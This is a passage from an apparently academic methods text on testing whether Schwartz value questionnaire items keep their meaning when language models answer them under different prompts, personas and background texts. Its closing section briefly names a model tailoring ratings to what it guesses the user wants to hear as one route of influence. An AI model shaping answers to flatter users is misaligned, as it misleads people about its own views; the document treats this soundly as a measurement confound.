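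Researchers therefore often use the comparative fit index, or CFI:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

The numerator is the misfit of the model being tested, and the denominator is the misfit of a model in which the portraits are unrelated. In the numerator, $df$ is the tested model's degrees of freedom. If the numerator is 250 and the denominator is 5,000, the CFI is 0.95. If requiring equal loadings raises the numerator to 300, the CFI drops to 0.94.

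That drop of 0.01 is the usual limit and comes from Cheung and Rensvold (2002), who simulated comparisons of two groups and examined 20 fit indexes. They recommended the change in CFI and two less common indexes because these didn't depend on the sample size or the complexity of the model. Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, ran two further simulation studies. Schwartz and Cieciuch apply Chen's cut-offs to the RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom, and the SRMR, which measures the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations, as well as to the change in CFI.

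| Constraint added | Largest drop in CFI | Largest rise in RMSEA | Largest rise in SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Equal intercepts | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

The SRMR limit is tighter for intercepts, in line with Chen's finding that this index reacts more to unequal loadings.

These limits are conventions, and other simulations support much stricter ones. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* found that a limit of 0.002 for the change in CFI generally worked well. A drop of 0.006 would pass the usual limit but fail this one. The values in the table are also meant for samples of more than 300, according to *Measurement invariance of the satisfaction with leisure satisfaction scale*. A study with 20 background texts may have thousands of runs but far fewer independent cases.

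The overall fit can also be good when one portrait is bad. If 17 of the 18 conservation portraits work the same way in every condition, a shift in the remaining one may barely change the CFI, even though it moves the score for that portrait's value by 0.3. It makes sense to examine the portraits for the value under study separately, whatever the overall fit.

Ratings on a six-point scale raise another difficulty because the factor model assumes continuous measurements. Models for ordered answers replace the intercept with thresholds, the points on the underlying scale where the rating moves from one option to the next. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that all of a portrait's thresholds may shift together, or only some of them. If a text makes a language model avoid "very much like me" but use the other five options as before, only the top threshold has moved.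 In a continuous factor model, this could look like a lower intercept or a lower loading.

The 0.01 rule may also work poorly when items have few answer options. Khademi (2023) found it unsuitable for detecting unequal intercepts in items with only two options. Schwartz's portraits have six, but if a model answers 5 or 6 in nearly every run, the data have little more detail than yes-or-no answers.

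Near-constant ratings also cause problems. A portrait that every run rates 6 has no variance, so it can't correlate with anything and its loading can't be estimated. If three runs in a thousand give a different rating, those three determine the loading. The CFI also becomes unstable, because its denominator is small when portraits hardly correlate. When a value rises but its ratings are already near the top of the scale, the ratings can't rise with it, which looks like a fall in the loading. A table of the answers to each portrait in each condition will show these cases before any model is fitted, and comparing those answers directly is safer than relying on a fit index.

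### When only some portraits fail

Full scalar invariance is hard to achieve, and researchers have developed several ways to proceed without it. One is partial invariance, in which some portraits keep equal loadings and intercepts and the others are free to differ. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used mood ratings from Minnesota and China to show that respondents can still be compared when some items work differently between groups.

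A common rule requires each value to have at least two portraits that are equal across conditions. In the border example, the strong-state and order portraits would meet this rule. The 21-portrait form has only two portraits for most values, so those values fail the rule if either portrait differs across conditions. In the 57-portrait form, every value can lose one portrait and still meet the rule.

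Approximate invariance lets every portrait's loading and intercept differ slightly between conditions. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, the differences between countries have a prior distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01, so the researcher expects about 95% of them to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The border text's 0.9 would be far outside that range.

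The allowance may still be too generous for a study of prompts. If a text raises two of the three intercepts by 0.2, both are still at the edge of the expected range, but the average for the value rises by 0.13, nearly as much as the 0.15 shift in the invented tradition study. Researchers also need to fix the variance in advance, because almost any questionnaire will pass if the variance is large enough.

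The alignment method starts from the configural model, in which every portrait may differ between conditions. It then sets the average and spread of the value in each condition so that a few of the remaining differences are large and many are close to zero. It was developed mainly for comparing many groups, so it suits a study with a dozen task contexts better than a comparison of two texts. In the border example, it should leave the average unchanged and assign the whole difference to the threat portrait, because the alternative requires shifts in two portraits.

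Wallin and Huang warn that partial invariance, approximate invariance and alignment rest on different assumptions and are not interchangeable. If the three methods give different shifts for the same data, the result depends on which portraits the researcher believes kept their meaning.

### Testing one portrait at a time

Educational testers check for the same problem one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning if respondents with the same level of the underlying trait answer it differently depending on their group. A difference in average ratings isn't enough to show this, because the groups may differ on the trait itself.

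Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, describe a test that uses logistic regression. For a portrait, the outcome could be whether the rating is 5 or higher:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\theta G$$

Here $P$ is the probability of such a rating, $\theta$ is an estimate of the respondent's value and $G$ is 1 after the border text and 0 otherwise. If $\beta_2$ differs from zero but $\beta_3$ does not, the text changes the log odds by the same amount at every level of the value. This is uniform differential item functioning, which corresponds to an unequal intercept. If $\beta_3$ differs from zero, the text's effect depends on the level of the value, which corresponds to an unequal loading.

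A significant coefficient may be too small to matter, so researchers usually report a measure of effect size with these tests. One measure is the increase in explained variation, a version of $R^2$, when the terms with $G$ are added to the regression. Cichrová and colleagues list two published sets of cut-offs for this measure. An increase of 0.10 is negligible under one set, where "moderate" starts at 0.13, but large under the other, where "large" starts at 0.07. They propose revised cut-offs, but only for items with two answer options and comparisons of two groups. For value scores, a more direct measure is how much the average changes when the portrait is left out.

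The test also needs a reliable estimate of $\theta$. A common estimate is the respondent's average on the other portraits for the same value, but it is wrong if one of those portraits has shifted. In the border example, a test of the order portrait would match runs on the average of the threat and strong-state portraits. The border text has raised that average by 0.45 without changing the value. Among runs with the same average, those with the border text therefore have a lower underlying value and will rate the order portrait lower. The test would flag the order portrait even though the text hasn't shifted it.

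The remedy is to match on anchor items, which are items the researcher has reason to believe work the same way in every condition. A wrong anchor gives a wrong answer that fits the data equally well. If the researcher anchors the border example on the threat portrait, they will conclude that the value rose by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1 standard deviations, and that the other two intercepts each fell by 0.9. The predicted ratings are the same as under the correct account.

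Without known anchors, a method has to assume something about the pattern of failures. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items whose true differences between two groups are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The trait shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences is their median. Here the median is 0, so the method recovers the truth. If the differences were 0, 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, the median would be 0.7, and the two items that had not changed would appear to have fallen by 0.7.

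A background text on a value's topic could easily affect most of that value's portraits, so it is better to choose anchors by their content before collecting answers. For the border text, the order portrait is a sensible anchor because it doesn't mention defence. The researcher can then repeat the analysis with the strong-state portrait as the anchor and report whether the conclusion changes.

### Why a shift in every portrait is ambiguous

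Suppose the border text raises the intercepts of all three security portraits by 0.4 without changing the value. With loadings of 0.8, raising the value by 0.5 would also raise all three ratings by 0.4. The two explanations predict the same ratings in every run, so no amount of data from these portraits can distinguish them.

The algebra shows why. Add any constant $c$ to the value and subtract $\lambda_i c$ from each intercept:

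$$(\tau_i - \lambda_i c) + \lambda_i(\eta + c) + \varepsilon_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Three portraits give three differences in average rating between conditions, and a change in the value can account for one of them. The test for equal intercepts can examine only the other two, which describe how the portraits moved relative to one another. The test for equal loadings has the same limitation. If all the loadings halve, the data look the same as if the loadings had stayed fixed while respondents differed half as much and the value shifted half as far.

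Passing every invariance test therefore doesn't prove that the portraits kept their meaning. The cheerful paragraph that raised every rating by 0.4 could pass, and the factor model would then make it look as if the language model cared more about everything. Centring the scores would reveal that mistake, but it wouldn't help when a text raises the ratings of only the three security portraits.

The researcher then needs evidence from outside those portraits to tell a change of meaning from a change in the value. They could write items about order and safety that have nothing to do with the state, and see whether their scores rise too. Choices and behaviour outside the questionnaire can also provide this evidence.

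### How people do on the same questionnaire

The Schwartz questionnaire doesn't fully pass these tests with people either. Schwartz and Cieciuch gave the final 57-portrait form to 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, in 32 language versions, and fitted a separate model for each of the four groups of values. The table shows the CFI of the configural model and how much it dropped at each later step.

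| Values | CFI, configural | Drop with equal loadings | Further drop with equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.006 | 0.070 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.007 | 0.068 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.011 | 0.107 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.018 | 0.120 |

Equal loadings are roughly compatible with the data for three of the four groups. Openness to change exceeds the CFI limit by 0.001, but Schwartz and Cieciuch count it as passing, and its RMSEA and SRMR are within their limits. Self-enhancement already misses the RMSEA standard at the configural step, partly because some portraits for the same value can be more alike than others. For achievement, being ambitious and being successful are closer to each other than either is to having others recognise one's achievements. None of the four groups would have equal loadings under the stricter CFI limit of 0.002.

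Equal intercepts fail clearly everywhere, with drops in model fit about seven to twelve times the usual limit. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore rule out comparing averages across the 49 groups. They had expected this result with so many groups and such a complex model. They did not test for partial scalar invariance, but suggest that smaller sets of countries might pass.

They also hold that equal loadings are enough to compare how groups rank the importance of values. In the border example, an unequal intercept alone moved societal security from seventh to third, which is a reason to doubt this claim.

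Data from people pass more of these tests when fewer groups are compared. In eight countries, an earlier version of the questionnaire had full or partial scalar invariance for ten of the nineteen values, at least across most of the countries. Tradition was among the nine that failed. All nineteen passed the approximate test on the same data, but only after the researchers doubled the permitted variance for stimulation, achievement and humility. A model passes this test if the 95% interval for its misfit includes zero, and tradition barely passed, with an interval from −0.6 to 76.6. In an earlier comparison of Poland and Germany, which used the 40-portrait form, every value except stimulation had scalar invariance.

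Researchers accept partial invariance in people, so it would be unfair to dismiss a shift in a language model's answers because the questionnaire falls short of full scalar invariance. But the human figures compare different countries, mostly in different languages, whereas the language model reads the same portraits in the same language after either a procession text or a gravel text. The portraits are therefore less likely to change meaning, and a drop of 0.07 in the CFI would be much more worrying between these conditions than across 49 cultures. Fitting the same measurement models to ratings from a randomised experiment on people, like the one suggested earlier, would give a closer standard.

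## What counts as a respondent when a model gives all the answers

Factor loadings come from differences between respondents. Under the factor model, the covariance between the ratings of portraits $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \lambda_i \lambda_j \,\text{Var}(\eta)$$

Several thousand people differ in how much they care about tradition, so $\text{Var}(\eta)$ is well above zero and the covariances between their answers can be used to estimate the loadings. If one language model answers the same prompt a hundred times, its answers may differ only by sampling noise. In that case $\text{Var}(\eta)$ is zero, and so is every covariance, whatever the loadings are.

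Software will usually return loadings anyway, because factor analysis builds factors even from correlations that arise by chance. The 57 portraits form 1,596 pairs, and with 100 runs of pure noise, about 80 of those pairs would correlate beyond ±0.2.

Researchers therefore need something that varies, and they have used four substitutes for a sample of people.

| Respondent | What makes the ratings differ | What equal loadings across conditions would mean |
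|---|---|---|
| Run | Sampling noise, plus earlier answers if the conversation is shared | One answer affects the next to the same degree |
| Prompt variant | Wordings, option orders or background texts | The variants move the same portraits together |
| Persona | Descriptions of people in the prompt | The model links descriptions to portraits in the same way |
| Model | Training | The portraits separate the models in the same way |

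### Repeated runs

If each portrait has its own conversation, the run number is only a label. The tradition rating from run 17 is no more connected to the stimulation rating from run 17 than to the one from run 42, so shuffling the run numbers separately for each portrait would lose no information. A quick test is to do this shuffle and rerun the factor analysis. If the solution looks much the same, there was no structure in it.

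In a shared conversation, the ratings are linked because the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. A tradition rating that is high by chance can raise the next one. The covariances then describe how closely later answers follow earlier ones, rather than values in the psychologist's sense.

Sühr and colleagues treated each run as a respondent in a worked example. They gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times at temperature 1.0, keeping earlier answers in the conversation. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 items, so these had no variance and dropped out. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in a sample of 470 people. Squaring a standardised loading gives the share of the item's variance that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained about 6% of the variance in GPT-4's answers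 and 36% in people's. For GPT-4, the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism (0.24), which it isn't supposed to measure.

They suggest that the item may measure open-mindedness less well in language models, or that the answers may not follow the same traits at all. There is also a duller possibility, which is that the runs differ less than people do. A standardised loading depends on the spread of the trait, $\sigma_\eta$, as well as on the raw loading $\lambda$ and the spread of the error, $\sigma_\varepsilon$:

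$$\lambda_{\text{std}} = \frac{\lambda\sigma_\eta}{\sqrt{\lambda^2\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

If an item has a raw loading of 0.75 among humans, and the trait and the error each have a spread of 1, its standardised loading is 0.75/1.25 = 0.60. If the model's runs had the same raw loading and error but only 0.34 of the human spread in the trait, the standardised loading would be 0.25. The item could therefore work the same way for humans and the model's runs and still produce the two published figures.

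The practical conclusion of Sühr and colleagues still holds, because an item that doesn't distinguish between runs can't be used to measure differences between them. But the gap between 0.25 and 0.60 doesn't show that the item means something different to GPT-4.

A comparison of prompt conditions has the same weakness, because a background text that makes the runs more alike will lower the standardised loadings even if every portrait keeps its meaning. Comparing raw loadings avoids this in principle, but both conditions must contain enough real variation to estimate those loadings.

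Rozen and colleagues ran 300 sessions in which the prompt contained only Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and its instructions. The answers tended either to be nearly identical across sessions or to include conflicting ratings of portraits for the same value.

### Prompt variants

Changing the prompt creates differences between respondents that sampling noise doesn't, but it matters what those differences are. In the gospel experiment, for example, each of the fifty "respondents" was a different ordering of the answer options.

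Suppose half the prompts list the options from "very much like me" downwards, half list them in reverse, and the model favours the options listed first. Suppose this makes every rating 0.3 higher than average in one half and 0.3 lower in the other. This adds 0.09 to the covariance of every pair of portraits, including pairs that should conflict, such as tradition and stimulation. If each rating has another 0.16 of variance from noise, every pair correlates at 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. A factor analysis then finds one strong factor, caused by the option order, on which all the portraits load at 0.6.

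The same bias will probably be present after both the procession text and the gravel text. The loadings will then match, and the questionnaire will pass the test for metric invariance, even though the loadings reflect only a preference for the top of a list. Subtracting the average for each option order before the analysis removes this factor, which is the only structure in this example.

Background texts are more interesting respondents. If the procession texts that raise one tradition portrait most also raise the others most, the portraits share something that the texts affect. This is close to what a study of background text wants to know. Two obstacles remain:

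- The gravel texts have, by design, no bearing on tradition, so they shouldn't differ in how much tradition they elicit. There is then no variance in that condition from which to estimate a loading.
- Ten texts supply at most nine independent dimensions of variation, far too few for a model of 57 portraits, and further runs of the same texts don't add any.

### Personas and the human value circle

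Personas supply more variation than any other change to a prompt, and they can reproduce human correlations surprisingly well. Rozen and colleagues compared the bare questionnaire with four ways of naming a respondent:

- a value anchor, such as an instruction to answer as a person who is "obeying all rules and laws"
- demographics, consisting of an age, a gender, an occupation and a hobby
- a persona of two or three sentences that the model itself had written
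- a title and surname

The models gave all 57 ratings in one reply. The researchers calculated how the nineteen values correlated across 300 sessions and drew a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They rotated this map to match the human one as closely as possible and added up the squared distances that remained, so zero would be a perfect match. The table gives the results at a temperature of 0.7.

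| Model | Bare questionnaire | Value anchor | Demographics | Written persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

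The value anchor is the only prompt that produces human-like correlations between values in all six models. A name doesn't help the two Llama models, but it helps the two Gemma models nearly as much as an anchor does. Average scores would not have shown most of these differences. Many combinations of model and prompt ranked the values much as people do, with rank correlations above 0.8, so a similar ranking doesn't show that the correlations between values are also human-like.

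Rozen and colleagues also explain where the correlations come from. The anchored value gets the highest score, its neighbours on the circle get slightly lower ones, and the scores keep falling until the opposite side. In most of the models the curve is close to a sine wave. If an anchor at angle $\theta$ gives the value at angle $a$ a score of $A\cos(a-\theta)$, and the anchors are spread evenly round the circle, then the correlation between the values at angles $a$ and $b$ is

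$$r_{ab} = \cos(a-b)$$

If nineteen values were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring values would correlate at 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart at 0, and opposite values at −1. Moving a single curve around the circle generates the whole human pattern.

The curve is a real finding about the models, because the prompt mentions one value and leaves the rest open. But the researchers chose to spread the anchors evenly. The list has 20 anchor phrases and the questionnaire has a male and a female version, so the 300 sessions came from at most 40 different prompts. The covariances describe what the model infers about a person from one phrase, not a population that existed before the researchers wrote the phrases.

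How researchers present the questions may also matter. For the Llama models, Rozen and colleagues also asked the questions one after another. At temperature zero, the prompt with value anchors gave a misfit of 0.18 either way for the 8B model, while the 70B model's misfit rose from 0.10 to 0.14. With written personas, the 70B model's misfit fell from 0.37 to 0.20. The figures for questions asked one after another are identical at both temperatures for three of the four prompts, which looks like a copying error, so these comparisons need some caution.

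### What richer descriptions add

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested the effect of describing each respondent in more detail. They used the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They had 37 models answer as 100 of these employees and gave the models more of each employee's profile at each step. A score from 0 to 1 combines how well the models matched the human distributions, correlations, reliability, links between scales and group differences.

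| Profile in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.52 |
| Gender and age | 0.67 |
| Also role and education | 0.61 |
| All 11 fields | 0.70 |
| Also a description of changes at the workplace | about 0.70 |

With no profile, all 100 "employees" get the same prompt, so the respondents in the first row are again repeated runs of one prompt. Personas clearly improve the match, but adding more detail doesn't steadily improve it further, and adding role and education made it worse on average.

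The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the model with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates answers with given distributions and correlations without a language model. Fitted to the other 163 employees' answers, the copula scored 0.82. It had the advantage of being fitted to human answers, but its score shows that a set of ratings can have human-looking correlations even when no respondent gave them.

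The models' answers were also too coherent. A common test checks whether two subscales are distinct enough to count as separate. On average, 67% of the pairs with a defined result failed this test in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the employees' answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may reduce a detailed profile to one general direction, such as "hardworking", and answer items from different subscales to match it. In a value study, this could make neighbouring values look like a single value.

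Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, asked whether richer personas capture the differences between individuals. They subtracted the average human answer to each item from each participant's answer and measured how well a model predicted the deviation. Across 133 items, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of the variance in these deviations with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with each participant's full record from earlier surveys.

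People aren't perfectly consistent, so no method could explain all the variation in their answers. In a related dataset, where the same participants answered the same items twice, 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable. Only 6.4 percentage points of this came from a general tendency to answer high or low. The other 54.8 points were specific to particular items, and the model recovered about a tenth of that variance. Participants' own earlier answers recovered 58%.

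Those item-specific differences matter here because a value profile belongs to the same part of the variance, the part that remains after centring removes a respondent's general tendency. Most items in these datasets weren't about values, so the exact shares may not hold for value items. The model did much better on the policy questions than elsewhere.

A wider spread of answers doesn't solve the problem, so variance alone can't show whether a model has improved. Training GPT-4.1 further on participants' earlier answers raised its median spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model recovered less of the item-specific signal, 1.71 points instead of 4.31.

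A study of prompts can use fictional personas and doesn't need to match real people. For such a study, the results of Ahn and colleagues limit how the findings can be described more than they limit the method. The covariances show how the model predicts people with certain descriptions would answer, and it would be a mistake to call them the value structure of those people.

### An invariance test with digital twins

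Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran an invariance test with personas as respondents. A digital twin is a model prompted with one real person's characteristics or earlier answers. Their test treats a personality questionnaire as a network in which related items form clusters, and it has two main steps:

1. Check whether the same items cluster together in both groups, and remove the ones that don't.
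2. Compare the loadings of the remaining items on their clusters.

On one personality inventory, no comparison between twins and people reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, and the twins' loadings were often stronger. On a second inventory, with another sample, all comparisons reached partial metric invariance, and fewer than half of the items differed.

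A prompt study is closer to their comparisons of one model given different amounts of personal information. For the first inventory, the clusters mostly stayed the same across these conditions, except with gpt-oss-120b. For the second, the loadings differed mainly when the model had little personal information, and differed less between conditions with similarly informative prompts. We would expect this if sparse prompts leave fewer real differences between the twins, but a change in how the model interprets the items could also explain it.

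Zhang and Ma also raise the problem that Gui and Toubia found with prices. A stated age of 65 may imply retirement, poor health or a lower income. Answers to two portraits may therefore correlate across personas because both relate to an attribute that nobody specified.

### Personas can't be the variation and the treatment

The rating of portrait $i$ by persona $p$ in condition $c$ can be written as

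$$x_{ipc} = \tau_i + \lambda_i(\eta_p + \delta_c) + \varepsilon_{ipc}$$

where $\eta_p$ is the value that the persona brings and $\delta_c$ is what the background text adds. If the same personas answer after the gravel and procession texts, $\eta_p$ cancels and the difference in ratings reflects $\delta$. If each condition has its own personas, the difference also includes the gap between the two sets. Personas who are on average 0.5 more traditional produce the same ratings as a text that raises tradition by 0.5.

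The problem is worse when the persona prompt is itself the treatment. Suppose one condition has no persona and the other tells the model to answer as somebody who walks in the harvest procession. Neither condition contains respondents who differ, so the loadings can't be estimated. Adding 300 different personas to the second condition alone would create variation there, but the loadings would then differ between conditions simply because only one condition has real variation.

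Giving both conditions the same 300 personas makes the loadings comparable, but the study then tests how the text affects a model that has already been told whom to answer as. If the procession text would otherwise have led the model to answer as a villager, an instruction to answer as a dentist from Leeds may prevent that. A null result with stated personas therefore can't rule out that the text creates an implicit persona when none is stated.

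A workable compromise is to have the model answer as the same personas in every condition to test whether the portraits keep their loadings, and to measure the value shift in separate runs without a persona. The personas should differ in ways that bear on values without stating them, because a persona that already rates every tradition portrait 6 can't rate them any higher after a text about tradition.

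Each persona also needs at least two runs per condition so the researcher can check whether the personas differ by more than noise. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran each of 30 profiles 20 times and found that, for the median model, 87% of the variance lay between profiles. With 300 personas, two conditions, two runs and a separate conversation for each of the 57 portraits, the study needs 68,400 calls. Using ten matched text pairs adds no calls if each persona gets only one pair.

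### Different models as respondents

The remaining option is to treat each model as one respondent, as psychologists treat each person. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for dimensions that the 45 scores shared. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance between models, and the second explained 12.0%.

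They call it the Pinocchio dimension and interpret it partly as a difference in how readily models claim to have experiences. Three raters who didn't know the hypothesis judged what agreeing with each of 300 items would imply about a person. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable items negatively. Both links held when the analysis included all six properties the raters judged. Telling the models to answer as a typical human reduced their disagreement on some items, and a score built from those items correlated at 0.86 with the component.

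The interpretation is only partial, as Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge. The six ratings explained 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. The 47.1% is a share of the variance in questionnaire scores, not in all the answers, and each score summarises the strongest pattern in its questionnaire. Some of these scores are based on very few models. For one questionnaire about coping, only two models had answered every item.

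Even so, the result is a serious warning for value questionnaires. Respondents to Schwartz's portraits rate how much the person described is "like me", and a model that does not claim personal goals may give low ratings to both ambition and kindness. A factor that separates such models from the others would look like a general value dimension. It could also have equal loadings in every prompt condition, since the same models would give low ratings each time.

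Values can also relate differently across models than within each model. Suppose three models have tradition and stimulation scores of (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) after the gravel text, and the procession text raises tradition by 0.3 and lowers stimulation by 0.3 in all three. The two values correlate perfectly across the models in both conditions, so a factor analysis of models would combine them, even though changing the text moves them in opposite directions within every model.

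Sampling is also a problem. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many derived from a few base models, and nobody has defined what a representative sample would be. Fifty models from a dozen companies are fewer than fifty independent respondents. Researchers can compare them to study how models differ, but that is a different question from how a paragraph in the prompt affects one model.

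### Working without a factor model

Many studies will have no suitable respondents, or will have them but be unable to fit a factor model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attempted an invariance check but left it out of their score because the factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter subscales. Researchers can still run some useful checks on the average ratings after each text.

One option is to report the shift for each portrait separately. Each matched pair of texts gives one difference per portrait, which can be calculated even if the underlying value does not vary. These differences would show when a text changes the answer to only one portrait, as the border text did.

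The researcher can also examine whether the shifts follow the topic of the text. Plisiecki and colleagues used raters who didn't know the hypothesis, and similar raters could judge how closely each portrait's wording relates to a harvest procession. If scores rise only for the portraits about customs, the model may be matching topics. If they rise by a similar amount for portraits about tradition that have little to do with processions, a change in the value becomes more plausible. This test works only if the raters agree. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked how far items depended on the human world, agreement was only 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they concluded that the rating was of limited use.

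The researcher can also express the value-circle check as a number. With $\Delta$ for the shift in a value between the gravel and procession texts, a simple measure is

$$K = \frac{\Delta_{\text{conformity}} + \Delta_{\text{security}}}{2} - \frac{\Delta_{\text{stimulation}} + \Delta_{\text{hedonism}} + \Delta_{\text{self-direction}}}{3}$$

The formula omits tradition, so a shift in the tradition portraits alone gives $K = 0$. Centring doesn't change $K$ because it subtracts the same amount from every value. A cheerful text that raises all the ratings equally doesn't change $K$ either. If conformity rises by 0.2 and security by 0.1, while stimulation falls by 0.2, hedonism falls by 0.1 and self-direction stays the same, $K$ is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Each text pair gives one value of $K$, and the sign-flipping test can show whether the average differs from zero.

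If the study has varied respondents but too few for a factor model, it can draw the kind of map that Rozen and colleagues used. A match that looks good should still be compared with chance. On a questionnaire about work engagement, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the models' factors and the employees' factors had an average similarity of 0.86, but shuffling the item labels still gave 0.76. For 10 of the 37 models, the match was no better than chance by the usual standard. The equivalent test for a value map is to shuffle the value names many times and count how often the misfit is as small as it was with the real names.

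None of these checks can replace an invariance test, and neither that test nor the item-by-item shifts can detect a change of meaning that affects every tradition portrait equally. A positive $K$ makes a change of wording or topic a less likely explanation, but it fits an implicit persona as well as it fits a value shift, because the value anchors showed that one phrase about a person can move the scores all the way round the circle.

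The claim should be correspondingly narrow. A study might report that one model rated all three tradition portraits 0.2 to 0.4 points higher after ten procession texts than after the matched gravel texts, and that its scores for conformity and security rose relative to those for stimulation, hedonism and self-direction. Others can check that result about the model's ratings, but it doesn't establish whether the model's values changed.

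## How background information comes to act as a persona

A text about a harvest procession can raise a model's tradition scores in at least four ways. It can supply a fact that bears on the answer, draw attention to a topic, hint at what the user would like to hear, or suggest who is answering. Only the last leads the model to answer as a persona, but all four can produce the same score.

### Four routes from a text to a rating

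Each text in the table could raise a model's rating of the portrait about following the customs of one's religion or family.

| Route | Background text | Why the rating might rise |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant fact | The county's harvest procession pays for meals for elderly residents. | The custom helps people, and the model already rates helping people highly |
| Salient topic | One county holds a harvest procession that is several generations old. | The prompt has just mentioned a custom |
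| User's wishes | I have organised our harvest procession for twenty years. | The user would probably like a high rating |
| Respondent | Here in our village we have walked in the harvest procession since I was a girl. | The model answers as a villager |

Influence on an answer is least objectionable when the background supplies a relevant fact. A person who cares about others could also rate a custom more highly after learning that it feeds the elderly. The higher rating is reasonable, but it comes from benevolence, so it would be wrong to report that tradition had become more important to the respondent.

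Whether salience is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Schwartz's questionnaire is meant to measure priorities that hold across situations, so a rating that is high only because a custom has just come up is biased. But if the researcher wants to know what the model prioritises while it discusses local customs, the topic's effect on the rating is part of what they are measuring.

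Tailoring the answer to the user is more serious because the rating then reflects the model's guess about the user's values. That may be useful to know, but it doesn't measure how much the model itself values tradition. Answering as a different person is worse still, because the researcher is then comparing a villager's ratings with an assistant's.

A formula helps to keep these cases apart. Let $a$ be a rating, $t$ the background text and $r$ a kind of respondent:

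$$P(a \mid t) = \sum_r P(r \mid t)\,P(a \mid r, t)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model answers as a given respondent after reading the text. The second is the chance that this respondent gives the rating. An implicit persona changes the first factor, while facts, salience and the user's wishes change the second.

In an invented example, a model rates tradition 3 when it answers as an assistant and 5 when it answers as a villager. It answers as a villager in 5% of runs after reading a text about gravel and in 20% after reading one about a procession. The average rating rises from 3.1 to 3.4, although the assistant's and villager's ratings stay the same. The average would rise just as much if the share of villager answers stayed at 5% and the assistant's rating rose by about 0.3.

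Published experiments on background text rarely separate the routes by which it affects a model's answers. Trhlik and colleagues did not distinguish changes in the model's preferences from its inferences about what the user expects, and they argue that their claims about context hold whatever the cause. That is fair for predicting what a model will choose while writing a news article, but a claim about its values requires knowing the cause. They also chose writing tasks partly because a task, unlike a persona, doesn't change who the model should act as. Their vlog condition fits this reasoning poorly, because they describe it as requiring the model to speak as the user who delivers the script.

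### What an explicit persona does

Explicit personas show how far scores can move when the prompt states who should answer. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince tested two personas for each of Schwartz's ten values. The forward persona for tradition was "an individual who values tradition, characterised by humble, custom, practice". The reversed persona did not value tradition and was described with three contrasting words. They also tested a control persona, "a neutral individual".

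The Lancaster University researchers gave GPT-4o mini all 57 portraits in one message, 300 times per persona. Every forward persona scored higher than the neutral one on its own value, and every reversed persona scored lower. The paper reports these differences as $t$ values, which can be converted to Cohen's $d$ by multiplying by $\sqrt{2/300}$, because each persona had 300 runs.

| Value | Forward persona ($d$) | Reversed persona ($d$) |
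|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 12.7 | −8.3 |
| Power (resources) | 10.0 | −2.7 |
| Stimulation | 9.4 | −4.7 |
| Security (societal) | 4.1 | −5.5 |
| Universalism (tolerance) | 1.6 | −7.4 |

These figures are very large because, as with the option orders in the GPT-3.5 experiments, the standard deviation doesn't come from differences between people. A rating can move by at most five points on a six-point scale, so a $d$ of 12.7 requires a standard deviation below 0.4. The differences between values also depend on how far each rating could still move. With a more general prompt, GPT-4o mini already rated tolerance near the top and wealth near the bottom, which probably explains the small forward effect for tolerance and the small reversed effect for wealth.

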